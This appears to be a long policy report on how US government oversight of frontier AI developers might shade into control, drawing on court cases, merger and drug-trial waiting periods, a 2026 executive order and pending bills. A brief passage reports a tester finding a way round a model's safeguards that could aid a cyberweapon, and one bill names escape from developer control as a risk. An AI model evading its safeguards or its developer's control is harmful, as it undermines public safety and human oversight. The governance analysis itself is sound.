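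The release ban would not affect internal deployment, since the bill defines deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody. The information duties would start much earlier, because the bill covers any company that takes steps to begin a training run above the threshold. The department could therefore learn a good deal about a run it had no power to stop.

The bill includes stronger powers only as proposals for Congress to consider. Within 360 days the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements. The programme would also develop options that could include nationalisation, which would give the state outright operational control. Anyone who fears that visibility leads to control could cite this, although under the bill Congress would have to vote on nationalisation.

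### What American courts have decided

American courts have had to distinguish oversight from control in disputes about a savings bank, a polluted chemical plant and insurance for gun owners. In each case, the court decided a narrower question than the one AI regulators face.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Gaubert* (1991) shows how far officials can go without issuing an order. Thomas Gaubert was chairman and largest shareholder of a Texas savings bank. Federal regulators asked him to withdraw from its management, and he agreed. In 1986 they threatened to close the bank unless its directors and managers left, and then recommended the replacements, including a chief executive who had worked for the regulators. They also advised the bank on hiring a consultant and on when to put its subsidiaries into bankruptcy, mediated salary disputes, and reviewed a draft lawsuit. The bank followed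 their advice every time, and the regulators never took formal action against it.

The bank turned out to be insolvent, and Gaubert sued the government for $100 million, alleging negligence. American law exempts the government from such claims when officials exercise judgement on grounds of public policy. An appeals court had ruled that the exemption covered policy decisions but not "operational actions", and that the regulators' actions became operational when they began to take part in management decisions. The Supreme Court rejected that distinction. It reasoned that running a bank from day to day also takes judgement, and that the regulators had acted for policy reasons, such as protecting the fund that insured deposits. They were still supervising the bank, even though they were constantly present and made forceful recommendations.

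The Court was deciding a claim for damages. It assumed that Gaubert's allegations were true, including his claim that the agency had "substituted its decisions for those of the directors and officers", and still ruled against him. It did not find that the bank's managers had remained in charge. If control belongs to whoever makes the decisions, the regulators seem to have had operational control over at least some of the bank's affairs.

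For AI, the case suggests that a developer could rarely recover its losses if it followed bad official advice about a training run. It does not settle whether an AI regulator may give such advice. The savings bank regulators had broad statutory powers and a published policy of supervising informally, while an agency that could only receive reports would have neither. *Susceptible to Faulty Analysis* (1997), a law review article, criticized the ruling and proposed protecting only decisions by officials who had the authority to weigh policy and had done so. Under that rule, a developer could more easily sue over an official's careless technical advice.

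*United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) comes closer to defining control. CPC International, later called Bestfoods, owned a company that ran a polluting chemical plant in Michigan. A federal law made anyone who operated such a plant liable for cleaning it up, and the Supreme Court had to decide when a parent company counts as an operator. It said that operating a plant means managing, directing or conducting its affairs, and under this law specifically those that concern hazardous waste or compliance with environmental rules.

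Owning the subsidiary and appointing its directors did not make CPC an operator, and monitoring the subsidiary's performance, supervising its budget or setting general policies would not have done so either. The Court asked whether the parent's actions at the plant were "eccentric under accepted norms of parental oversight". A CPC employee with no position at the subsidiary had reportedly issued directives about how it should respond to environmental regulators. The Court thought this might be enough to make CPC an operator, and sent the case back to the lower courts to decide.

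AI regulators could borrow the Court's focus on the activity and ask whether officials run the training, the tests or the release, however much power they have over the company in general. An inspector who reads all the safety results is still overseeing, but starts helping to operate the laboratory when they tell engineers which experiment to do next.

The Court's list of harmless activities applies less well to regulators. An owner may normally supervise a subsidiary's budget because the money is ultimately its own, but a regulator that approved a developer's computing budget would be deciding how large its training runs could be. Government oversight of frontier developers also has no "accepted norms" yet. Parent companies have supervised subsidiaries for more than a century, but governments have overseen these developers for only a few years, so nobody can yet say what kind of oversight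 would be eccentric.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) concerned a regulator's informal pressure on companies she oversaw. Maria Vullo headed New York's Department of Financial Services, which will receive developers' reports under the RAISE Act. The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that in 2018 she told executives of the insurer Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated breaches of insurance law if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She later sent letters encouraging the companies she regulated to review their ties with the NRA.

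The Court held unanimously that the NRA had plausibly alleged that Vullo violated its right to free speech. Officials may try to persuade companies but may not coerce them into suppressing someone's views. To tell the difference, courts look at the official's authority, what the official said and how the company reacted. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) says courts have to draw "fine lines" between convincing and coercing.

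An AI regulator that hinted at an investigation unless a developer postponed a training run would fit much of this description. But the decision protects speech, and asking a developer to delay training for safety reasons is not obviously an attempt to suppress anyone's opinions. The decision would apply more clearly if officials pressed a company to make its model avoid certain political views, or to stop working with a group that had criticised the government.

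### Whether visibility leads to control

These cases give some support to an argument against any requirement that companies report their plans. Its premises are that anyone who hears of a plan in advance can object to it, that companies yield to objections from a body with power over them, and that officials who expect blame for whatever they knew about will object more often. If all this is true, a duty to report would gradually give officials control that no legislature had voted for.

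Advance notice lets officials object to specific plans. They can complain about AI in general without any reports, but to ask a company to postpone a training run planned for April until June, they need to know about the run. Notice does not determine whether the company has to comply, and it is less useful for raising objections if it arrives only days before the run. Making such objections possible is part of the purpose of reporting. If nobody could ever object to a reported plan, officials could use the report only to prepare for it.

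Whether companies yield depends on what the objecting body can do to them. In *Gaubert*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated an observation from 1963 that banks tend to follow regulators' recommendations without formal proceedings because regulators can end their deposit insurance, which few banks could survive. An agency that can only fine a developer $1 million has much less influence. But a developer may also worry about other parts of the government, which buy its products, control its exports and decide whether to approve its mergers. A reporting office with almost no powers of its own could still intimidate developers if it passed what it learned to agencies with those powers.

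The prediction about blame is plausible but rests on little direct evidence. The invented numbers from the earlier comparison of reports illustrate what it implies. In that example, 5% of plans were dangerous, and intervening was worthwhile once the chance of danger passed 8%. Fear of blame would make a missed danger seem worse to an official than it is. If it seemed more than 1.6 times as bad as it really was (8% divided by 5%), an official who received only bare notices, with nothing to separate one plan from another, would object to every plan.

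A plan that the short report doesn't flag has only about a 1.2% chance of being dangerous, so an official would have to exaggerate the harm about sevenfold before objecting to unflagged plans as well. On these numbers, officials would object to every plan far more readily after a thin notice than after an informative report. Officials may also get blamed for delays, especially if a rival country's developers pull ahead, which would make them less likely to object.

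In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should collect much more information now while avoiding licensing. They expect a better-informed government to react less heavy-handedly in an emergency, because an ignorant one may panic and impose harsh or incompetent rules. They also mention that the companies covered by the Commerce Department's 2024 reporting proposal did not oppose its basic idea, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes. This suggests the companies did not expect reporting to lead quickly to control, though they may only have thought the proposal was mild.

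Their forecast about emergencies is still untested, and their warning that systems of regulation are hard to change once they exist weakens their case. If that warning is right, an office that began by receiving reports might well survive, grow and ask for more powers. Visibility therefore does tend to lead to control, but how strongly depends on what officials may do with a report.

### Limiting the power to object

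A legislature can weaken the tendency by publishing the permitted grounds for objection in advance. If the law let officials object only to inadequate security or missing safety tests, a company that had both could refuse to discuss the size of its model. Broad grounds such as "the public interest" would give the company almost no protection. Narrow grounds might omit a new kind of danger, so the law would need a way to add grounds openly.

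Another safeguard is to give legal force only to written orders. In *Gaubert* the statutes provided only for formal proceedings, but the Court found nothing in them that prevented informal supervision. A legislature that wants to rule out informal pressure therefore has to say so. Officials often get their best information from informal conversations, so the law could let them ask questions informally while stating that no company has to act on an unwritten objection. Companies might still comply to stay on good terms, and some would prefer a quiet request to a published order. Requiring officials to record every request to change a plan would at least let a legislature see how often this happened.

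Time limits reduce delay by letting a company proceed if officials do not object within a set period, such as 30 days. This prevents the open-ended testing that the Senate bill might permit, but if the limit is too short, officials would approve plans they had not understood.

A right of appeal would let the company challenge bad objections, but only if the company used it. Gaubert's trial court remarked that he had cooperated when he could have refused, and that this gave him no right to sue. A company that changes its plan after a phone call may be in the same position, with no order to challenge. Lawsuits afterwards are also slow. The NRA won in the Supreme Court in 2024, but a unanimous appeals court panel decided in July 2025 that Vullo had qualified immunity, as ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported. This doctrine protects officials from paying damages unless the law they broke was clearly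 established at the time. The NRA (2025) asked the Supreme Court to look at the case again, and the Court declined on 23 February 2026, almost eight years after the meeting at Lloyd's, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. An AI developer would need a decision within weeks, because its computers would sit idle while its rivals kept working.

Of these limits, published grounds and a record of requests look most useful, because they work even when a company doesn't want to challenge its regulator. Written orders and appeals mainly protect companies that are willing to do so.

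### What the power to override does to a company's effort

Even a regulator that overrides companies only for good reasons may change how they behave. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why with an economic model of a superior and a subordinate, such as a chief executive and a division manager. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A superior who has the right to decide but knows little about the options will usually approve whatever the subordinate proposes, for fear of picking something worse. The subordinate then has real authority.

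This describes a licensing body with too few experts quite well. The body formally decides which training runs may go ahead, but in practice it approves what the developers submit. In the model, the superior gains real authority by becoming informed, which is why information and control are hard to separate.

The subordinate has to work to find a good option, and has less reason to do so if the superior is likely to choose something else. In a simplified version for a developer and its regulator, let E be the chance that the regulator is informed and overrides the company's choice. The company's effort, measured as its chance of finding a good option, is e. Suppose that finding one is worth 0.8 to the company if it gets its way, and that the effort costs it e²/2. The company then chooses e to maximise

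(1 − E) × 0.8 × e − e²/2,

and the best choice is e = (1 − E) × 0.8. If the regulator overrides the company 10% of the time, effort is 0.72. If it overrides half the time, effort falls to 0.4. If the regulator sees everything but cannot override, effort stays at 0.8.

The full model slightly weakens the case for letting a regulator see plans without being able to override them. In that model, an informed superior who cannot overrule a subordinate can still suggest a plan, and a subordinate who expects useful suggestions searches a little less. If the regulator were informed half the time and its suggestions were worth a quarter as much to the company as the company's own best plan, the company's effort would be 0.7, still far above 0.4.

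The power to override also affects what companies tell regulators. If the regulator cannot override, the company in the model never loses by helping it learn more, because the worst that can follow is an unhelpful suggestion. If the regulator can override, sharing information makes an override more likely, so the company wants to share only if the regulator's preferred plan would be good enough for it too. With effort at 0.4, that plan must be worth more than 40% of the company's own favourite. A regulator with the power to override can therefore still hear a lot if its aims are close to the company's, but the power will reduce what it hears if their aims are far apart. Real companies also have other reasons to withhold information, including the risk of leaks.

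Superiors can limit the damage by intervening rarely. Aghion and Tirole describe superiors who build a reputation for overruling only important decisions, and arrangements in which the subordinate can start a project and the superior can stop it later at a high cost. A law that limited the regulator to published grounds for objection would have a similar effect. If the regulator is informed about half of all plans but may override only the most serious tenth of those, the chance of an override is 5%, and effort recovers to 0.76. A superior with little time to investigate tends to approve the proposal, so short deadlines help preserve the company's initiative but weaken the check on it.

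The model leaves out most of what makes AI dangerous. It includes payoffs only for the superior and the subordinate, so it omits harm to anyone else. Its basic version also assumes that the subordinate's favourite project is never bad for the superior, whereas a company's favourite training run could be very bad for the public. The model does not separate effort spent speeding up risky research from effort spent improving safeguards. Many people would welcome it if the threat of an override reduced the first kind, but not if engineers stopped looking for better safeguards because they expected officials to choose them. The model also ignores competition between developers, which would keep them searching for better models even under a strict regulator. Nobody has measured the numbers in the simplified version for any AI company.

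Aghion and Tirole point out that their result does not apply when everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong. Closer monitoring of taxpayers, or of managers who might embezzle, makes them behave better because the task is to catch a known offence, not to find a good idea. The same applies to a rule against training a powerful model without protection from theft. Officials could enforce it strictly, with the power to stop the training run, and the developer would have more reason to secure its model and no less reason to think about what to train. Developers lose initiative when officials use that power to replace a lawful plan with one they like better.

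## Advance notice and waiting periods: mergers, drug trials and AI models

Two long-standing American systems let officials stop a company's plan but not choose a different one. Companies that want to complete a large merger must tell the government and then wait 30 days, and so must companies that want to test a new drug on people. In June 2026 President Trump also chose 30 days for the government's early access to new AI models, but he left out most of the rules that limit the older systems.

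### How a waiting period works

If a law of this kind covered training runs, it would need a trigger that companies could check for themselves, such as a planned run of more than 10²⁶ computational operations. A company planning such a run might file a notice on 1 March describing the run, its security and the tests that staff would carry out. It would then have to wait 30 days while officials read the notice and asked questions. The company could start on 31 March unless officials objected before then on a ground listed in the law, such as poor protection against theft.

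Under this system, a firm may proceed if the regulator does not respond within the waiting period, whereas an ordinary licence requires approval first. When the office that handles notices is short of staff, the public bears the risk, because a dangerous plan can go ahead before anyone there has read the notice.

Procedural details can change how much power officials have. If they can declare a notice incomplete and restart the clock, 30 days may turn into 90. The law also has to settle whether, after an objection, officials must convince a judge that the plan is harmful or the company must convince officials that it is safe. Putting the burden on the company can turn a power to object temporarily into something close to a veto. American merger law puts the burden on officials, while the rules on drug trials put most of it on the company.

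### Mergers

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to report large mergers to the FTC and the Justice Department, which both enforce competition law. Before the Act, the agencies often sued after the companies had combined their factories and staff, when separating them was slow and expensive.

Whether companies must report a merger in advance depends mainly on the value of the deal. The FTC publishes the threshold every year, and for 2026 it is $133.9 million. Both companies file a form, along with documents in which their executives analysed the deal, and then wait 30 days (15 for a cash offer made directly to shareholders). Most deals then go ahead, but in roughly two or three out of every hundred, officials issue a "second request", a demand for many more documents and data. The companies must then wait until 30 days after they have substantially complied, and complying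 usually takes months. They often agree to wait longer, because an agency that runs out of time may sue to block the deal.

An agency that still objects has to ask a federal judge for an injunction to block the merger, and show that the deal is likely to break the law against mergers that may substantially lessen competition. The companies bear the delay until the judge rules.

Once the waiting period ends, companies can complete a merger, but the government can still challenge it later. The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012, then sued in 2020 to undo the purchase. A judge ruled for the company in November 2025.

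Congress exempted merger filings from public records requests, and the agencies may reveal them only to Congress or in legal proceedings. Companies that ignore the waiting period face penalties of more than $50,000 a day, and buyers must not start running the target company before it ends. In January 2025 three oil companies agreed to pay $5.6 million because the buyers had taken over some of the target's business decisions during the wait. A waiting period for AI would need a similar rule about what counts as starting, because a developer could otherwise call the first weeks of a training run a test.

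Companies have disputed how much information officials can demand at the outset. In February 2025 the FTC introduced a new merger form that required companies to explain their reasons for a deal, describe where their products competed and hand over more internal documents. The FTC estimated that the form would add an average of 68 hours of work to each filing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued, and in February 2026 a federal judge in Texas threw the form out, concluding that the FTC had not shown that the form's benefits justified its costs. Every company that filed had to do the extra work, although officials would ask further questions about only a few of the deals. Officials designing a notice for AI training runs could face the same objection, though the total burden would be much smaller because there are so few developers.

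### Drug trials

The FDA's trigger is simpler. A company that wants to give an unapproved drug to people in a trial must first submit an application, however small the trial. The application includes the results of animal tests, details of how the company makes the drug, the plan for the trial and the qualifications of the doctors who will run it. The trial can start 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency delays it with a "clinical hold".

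The FDA can impose a hold by phone, without a judge's permission. Its published regulations list the grounds. For a first trial in people, they include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, unqualified doctors, misleading information in the brochure that the doctors receive, and too little information from the company to judge the risk. Because of this last ground, the company has to supply enough evidence to show that the risk is reasonable, and the FDA does not have to prove that the drug is dangerous.

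After imposing a hold, the FDA must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days. Once the company has answered every point, the agency has another 30 days to reply. But the FDA's silence no longer counts as permission, so the trial cannot begin until the agency lifts the hold. The agency can also stop a trial already under way.

A company also needs the FDA's explicit approval to sell a drug, after years of trials. People who propose "an FDA for AI" usually mean something like this final approval. The notice before a trial is more like notice of a planned training run or of a new model's first use by staff, because in each case officials have to judge something whose effects nobody has yet observed.

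The two systems probably differ because the harm from a bad merger is easier to undo. If a judge wrongly allows a merger, customers may pay higher prices for years, but a court can still break up the company. An injured volunteer in a drug trial may never recover. Frontier AI is closer to the drug trial, since a company cannot recall stolen model weights. However, the FDA has decades of experience with animal tests, and officials have no comparable evidence for predicting what a new AI model will do. If AI regulators copied the FDA's burden of proof without having such evidence, they could hold up almost any training run on the ground that they knew too little.

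### Executive Order 14409

Government testers had access to some AI models before 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to this in 2024, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) now runs the tests. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later made similar agreements. Officials were not blocking releases under these agreements, but their reviews could affect how and when new models reached the public, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not make the test results public or cover every frontier developer.

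Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing AI models before release (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Developers could ask whether a model was a "covered frontier model", give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The public might have to wait longer than 30 days, because the partners would receive the model first. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made the reviews mandatory, and that a draft from May allowed 90 days.

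The order resembles a waiting period but lacks several of its features. Companies planning a merger can look up the threshold that applies to them, but the threshold for AI models is classified, so developers have to ask. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, decides how much hacking ability makes a model "covered", and the government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate". The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that companies might not know in advance whether their models met the threshold.

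On paper, the order gives the government a chance to look at a model but no power to delay its release. It sets no grounds for objection and no consequence for a company that releases its model during the 30 days. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and that courts would have stopped him if he had tried.

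### The summer of 2026

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models. The ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

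The government did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely relied on export control law, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without consulting the public. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. The law applies most clearly to model weights, which ordinary users never receive. Using a model over the internet has not traditionally counted as exporting it, and in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the law to remote access. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that favours limited government, also doubted that Congress had meant the rules to cover AI models.

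David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyberweapon. He said that the government asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic said that a tester had found a narrow flaw exposing a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models could also find. Outsiders could not tell who was right, because neither side had to present its evidence to a judge before the models went offline.

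The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that access returned on 1 July. The models had been unavailable for 19 days.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, saying the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI also said it did not think this kind of process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From laissez faire to licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly, which it did the next day. On 21 July Google announced that it too had shared a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, with the government before release (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: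 White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework by the deadline, but it did not publish the document. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. Officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies the next day, which gave those firms an advantage over developers that had not seen it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and a month later, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

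Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people who attended the briefings. According to their accounts in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks but defines neither term clearly. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. That is a strange gap in a system meant to catch dangerous models before release, because a developer can withdraw a closed model but not published weights. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the finished version. The tests will then apply to the model customers receive, but the government will learn nothing about a training run until it is over.

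### Is it licensing?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that the government has built a licensing system without asking Congress. It concedes that no single step amounts to licensing and bases its case on the order of events. After the government had forced Anthropic's models off the market, OpenAI accepted a limited launch and waited for approval. It is hard for a company to refuse a request from officials who have just shut down a competitor's product.

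The administration says the framework is voluntary, and the order supports this. A developer that declines to take part breaks no law. The export controls did not rest on the order, and according to Sacks, they were a last resort after Anthropic refused to act. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, which suggests it was not creating a rule for every release.

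Knowing what happens to a company that refuses a request would help decide between these readings. Anthropic is the only company known to have refused, and the government forced its models offline. But the Pentagon had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, so the government might have treated another developer differently. OpenAI agreed to a limited release, so its case doesn't show what the government would have done if it had refused. Google's account of sharing its model mentions no delay.

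This evidence shows that the government could stop a release and that companies had reason to take its requests seriously, but not that every new model needs permission. "Licensing in practice" is a fair description of what OpenAI went through with GPT-5.6, though the system was less orderly than the phrase suggests. A licensing body usually publishes its requirements and gives reasons for a refusal, whereas OpenAI had to wait 13 days for a broad launch with no published standard for its model to meet. That can be worse for a company than a licence, because it doesn't know what would satisfy the officials.

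De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) makes a similar point by contrasting a governance process with a "reservation of discretion". She accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but objects that nobody has defined when the 30 days start, what justifies an extension or what happens when the time runs out. The framework may answer these questions, and if it does, the administration could easily support its own account by publishing the text.

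### Proposals for AI

Several proposals would replace this arrangement with written rules. They differ most in who bears the delay and who has to prove something before officials can stop a company.

| System or proposal | Who bears the delay | Who must prove what | If officials do not act in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger review | The companies, for 30 days or until 30 days after they answer a second request | The agency must convince a judge that the deal probably breaks competition law | The merger can go ahead, but the agency can still sue |
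| Drug-trial notice | The company, for 30 days or until the FDA lifts a hold | The company must supply enough evidence to judge the risk | The trial can start |
| Executive Order 14409 | A company that takes part, for up to 30 days | The order requires no proof from either side | The order does not specify |
| Notice of training runs | Nobody, if the company files early | The company must describe its plan | The run can start |
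| Pre-approval of training runs | The company, until officials decide | The company must show that the risk is low enough | The run cannot start |
| OpenAI's proposal | The company, up to a deadline set by law | Officials report their findings, and the company explains its response | The company can release the model without penalty |
| American AI Security Act | The company, for 30 days, with a possible 30 more | The company must generally carry out the NSA's recommendations | The company can release the model |
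| Anthropic's draft bill | The government, while it prepares and argues its case | The government must show a judge an imminent catastrophic risk | The model stays available |

For training runs, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would begin with notice alone, which need not delay anyone, and might later require approval. The paper suggests that a government could enforce the notice requirement by making access to large numbers of advanced chips conditional on compliance, and by halting runs that companies had failed to report. Approval would work as it does for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. A run would not go ahead unless regulators could be assured that the risks were low enough.

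Requiring approval instead of notice would shift both the delay and the burden of proof to the company. The company would also have to prove things about a model whose abilities it can only forecast. A waiting period could avoid this problem if officials could object only to things they can check at that stage, such as security, plans for testing during the training run, and the company's ability to stop the run.

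According to the paper, each developer would carry out frontier runs only once or twice a year, few enough to make individual review manageable. That estimate may already be out of date. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, though they may not have come from three separate pretraining runs.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to undergo a federal evaluation by CAISI before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block the model. The company would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, for instance because it was understaffed, the company could release the model without penalty.

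Under this plan, officials could not stop a model, so they would never have to prove that it was dangerous. A company that rejected their advice would have to defend the decision in public and might later be liable for severe harm. Khan (2026), in a critique also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that liability cannot undo a catastrophe. She also notes that the evaluation would constrain companies least when CAISI was busiest.

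Suppose five developers each release a new frontier model every two months, or 30 models a year in total, and CAISI has two teams that each take 30 days per evaluation. The teams could complete about 24 evaluations a year, so at least six models would be released without one, even if releases were evenly spaced. Companies often release models within days of each other, so more would go unevaluated. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it misses a deadline, instead of automatically letting the company release its model. That would help with a temporary rush, but if CAISI were permanently short of staff, the queue would only get longer.

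The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, comes closest to the drug-trial system. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before their first release and again after substantial changes. They would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and that release would generally depend on carrying out its recommendations. As in OpenAI's plan, the company could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

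Requiring companies to follow the NSA's recommendations would give the agency considerable power. The FDA can put a trial on hold because the risk is unreasonable, but the company then decides how to redesign it. An NSA recommendation could specify the new design. The extent of this power would depend largely on whether the Commerce Department, which would write the detailed regulations, limited the recommendations to particular dangers.

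Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The Commerce Department would have to take its case to a federal court in Washington. No other agency could suspend a model (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*).

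Independent evaluators would periodically examine the companies and their models. The companies could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. But the evaluators would not need a licence, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that they would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. He still called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, though he considers it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

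Like merger law, the draft relies on the courts, but it seems to omit the fixed waiting period that keeps a merger on hold while officials investigate. A developer could apparently release a model while officials were still gathering evidence. Officials would also find it hard to show that a risk is imminent, as the draft requires. If experts estimated a 10% chance that a model would help someone kill 1,000 people within two years, the expected number of deaths would be 100, twice the draft's threshold, but a judge could reasonably decide that the harm was not imminent. Officials could almost never use this standard against a planned training run, because a model that does not yet exist can hardly pose an imminent danger.

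Anthropic has a reasonable argument for making officials go to court. In June the government shut down its models without publishing any standard or convincing a judge, and the draft bill would seem to prevent a repeat. But the framework Anthropic published that month was more demanding. According to Quartz (2026), it would have let the government block or delay releases that posed catastrophic risks. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies with large AI revenue or research spending. Khan compares the plan to aviation safety testing and says the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft bill represents the framework's proposals. Both would let the government block a model, but the bill would make officials wait for an imminent disaster, which is much harder for them than checking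 whether a model has passed its tests.

Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws, but the rewrite would not change the standard for blocking a model. None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in January will have to be reintroduced.

### What limited the older systems

Merger and drug officials can delay companies, but a company can usually predict when and why they will. It can check public rules to see whether it has to file, and it knows how long the first wait will last and what officials can object to. These limits matter more often than the courts do, since few companies take a dispute to court. The FDA can put a trial on hold without a judge, but it must rely on listed grounds and give written reasons, which makes it harder to impose a hold for an unrelated reason.

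The agencies can get more time than the deadlines allow, because a company facing a second request will often agree to postpone its merger, much as OpenAI agreed to postpone its broad launch. Unlike OpenAI, the merging company knows which law the agency would have to invoke in court and how judges have applied it.

Officials could publish the abilities that trigger a review of an AI model and keep the test questions secret. De Mooy points out that export controls have long used published thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government's methods of assessment stay classified. She also wants permission by default when the time runs out, written reasons, and a right of appeal to another authority. To restrict a model for longer, the government would have to identify a law that allowed it.

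Ordinary appeals would be too slow for a case like Anthropic's. A short emergency hold, which would lapse unless a judge extended it, would let officials act on an urgent warning without waiting for a full trial. It would delay the company by a few days, and the government would then have to prove its case. This is stricter on developers than Anthropic's draft, but it would still have subjected the June order to outside review.

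### Whether AI testing fits into 30 days

Regulators meet the 30-day deadlines for mergers and drug trials partly because companies do most of the work beforehand. The FDA spends the month reading the results of animal tests that the company has already done. Merger officials use their month to pick out the few deals that need a proper investigation. Under Executive Order 14409, by contrast, the government begins its own tests after it receives a model.

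Some of that testing should fit within the waiting period, because running a model on a set of hacking problems that officials already have takes computing power and a modest amount of time. Khan notes that evaluations are cheap compared with training, and that expert staff and computers cleared for classified work are scarcer.

Searching for unknown faults is harder to finish on schedule. Suppose a team has a 5% chance each day of finding a serious way round a model's safeguards. It would have about a 79% chance of finding it within 30 days (1 − 0.95³⁰) and about a 95% chance within 60. These numbers are invented, and real testers may find the easy faults early, but 30 days without finding a fault would still be only moderate evidence that the safeguards worked. The Congressional Research Service also warns that the review period may be too short to identify the risks.

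The month-long review would be more useful if companies submitted their own test results on the first day, as drug companies do, and gave earlier notice of training runs. Officials could then prepare in advance and concentrate on gaps in the testing. They could clear most models within 30 days and extend the review only when a specified test had gone badly, much as merger officials make a second request for information. That would take a little pressure off the government's experts and shorten the wait for models that raised no concern.

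Thirty days will not be enough for every question. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. A review just before release also comes too late to inform decisions about internal use. A drug company has to file before the first volunteer takes the drug, but none of these proposals would clearly make an AI developer wait before its own staff start using a new model.

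## Continuous supervision: banks, nuclear plants and the proposal for AI

An AI developer makes decisions about its models every day, not only in the month before a release. Large banks and nuclear plants also make decisions daily, so the officials who oversee them watch continuously instead of waiting for a notice. This approach, called supervision, gives officials standing powers to demand information and some discretion over how to respond. Supervisors can learn of a plan while managers are still arguing about it, and no one has to define what counts as a plan.

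### How officials supervise a large bank

Officials monitor the largest American banks continuously and typically examine each one several times a year, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest banking groups. Team members spent much of their time reading the bank's own risk reports, some of them daily. They also met regularly with people from the board down to individual business units, and could ask how managers had concluded that a risky decision was sound.

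Examiners concentrate on how a bank manages its risks. In late 2025, for example, they reviewed the assumptions about depositors that banks used in their own crisis simulations. They can criticise a bank for overestimating its customers' loyalty, but they do not choose its customers or investments. Supervisors assess managers and their methods but, as the Federal Reserve wrote in a 2023 review of a bank failure, "do not manage or run the banks".

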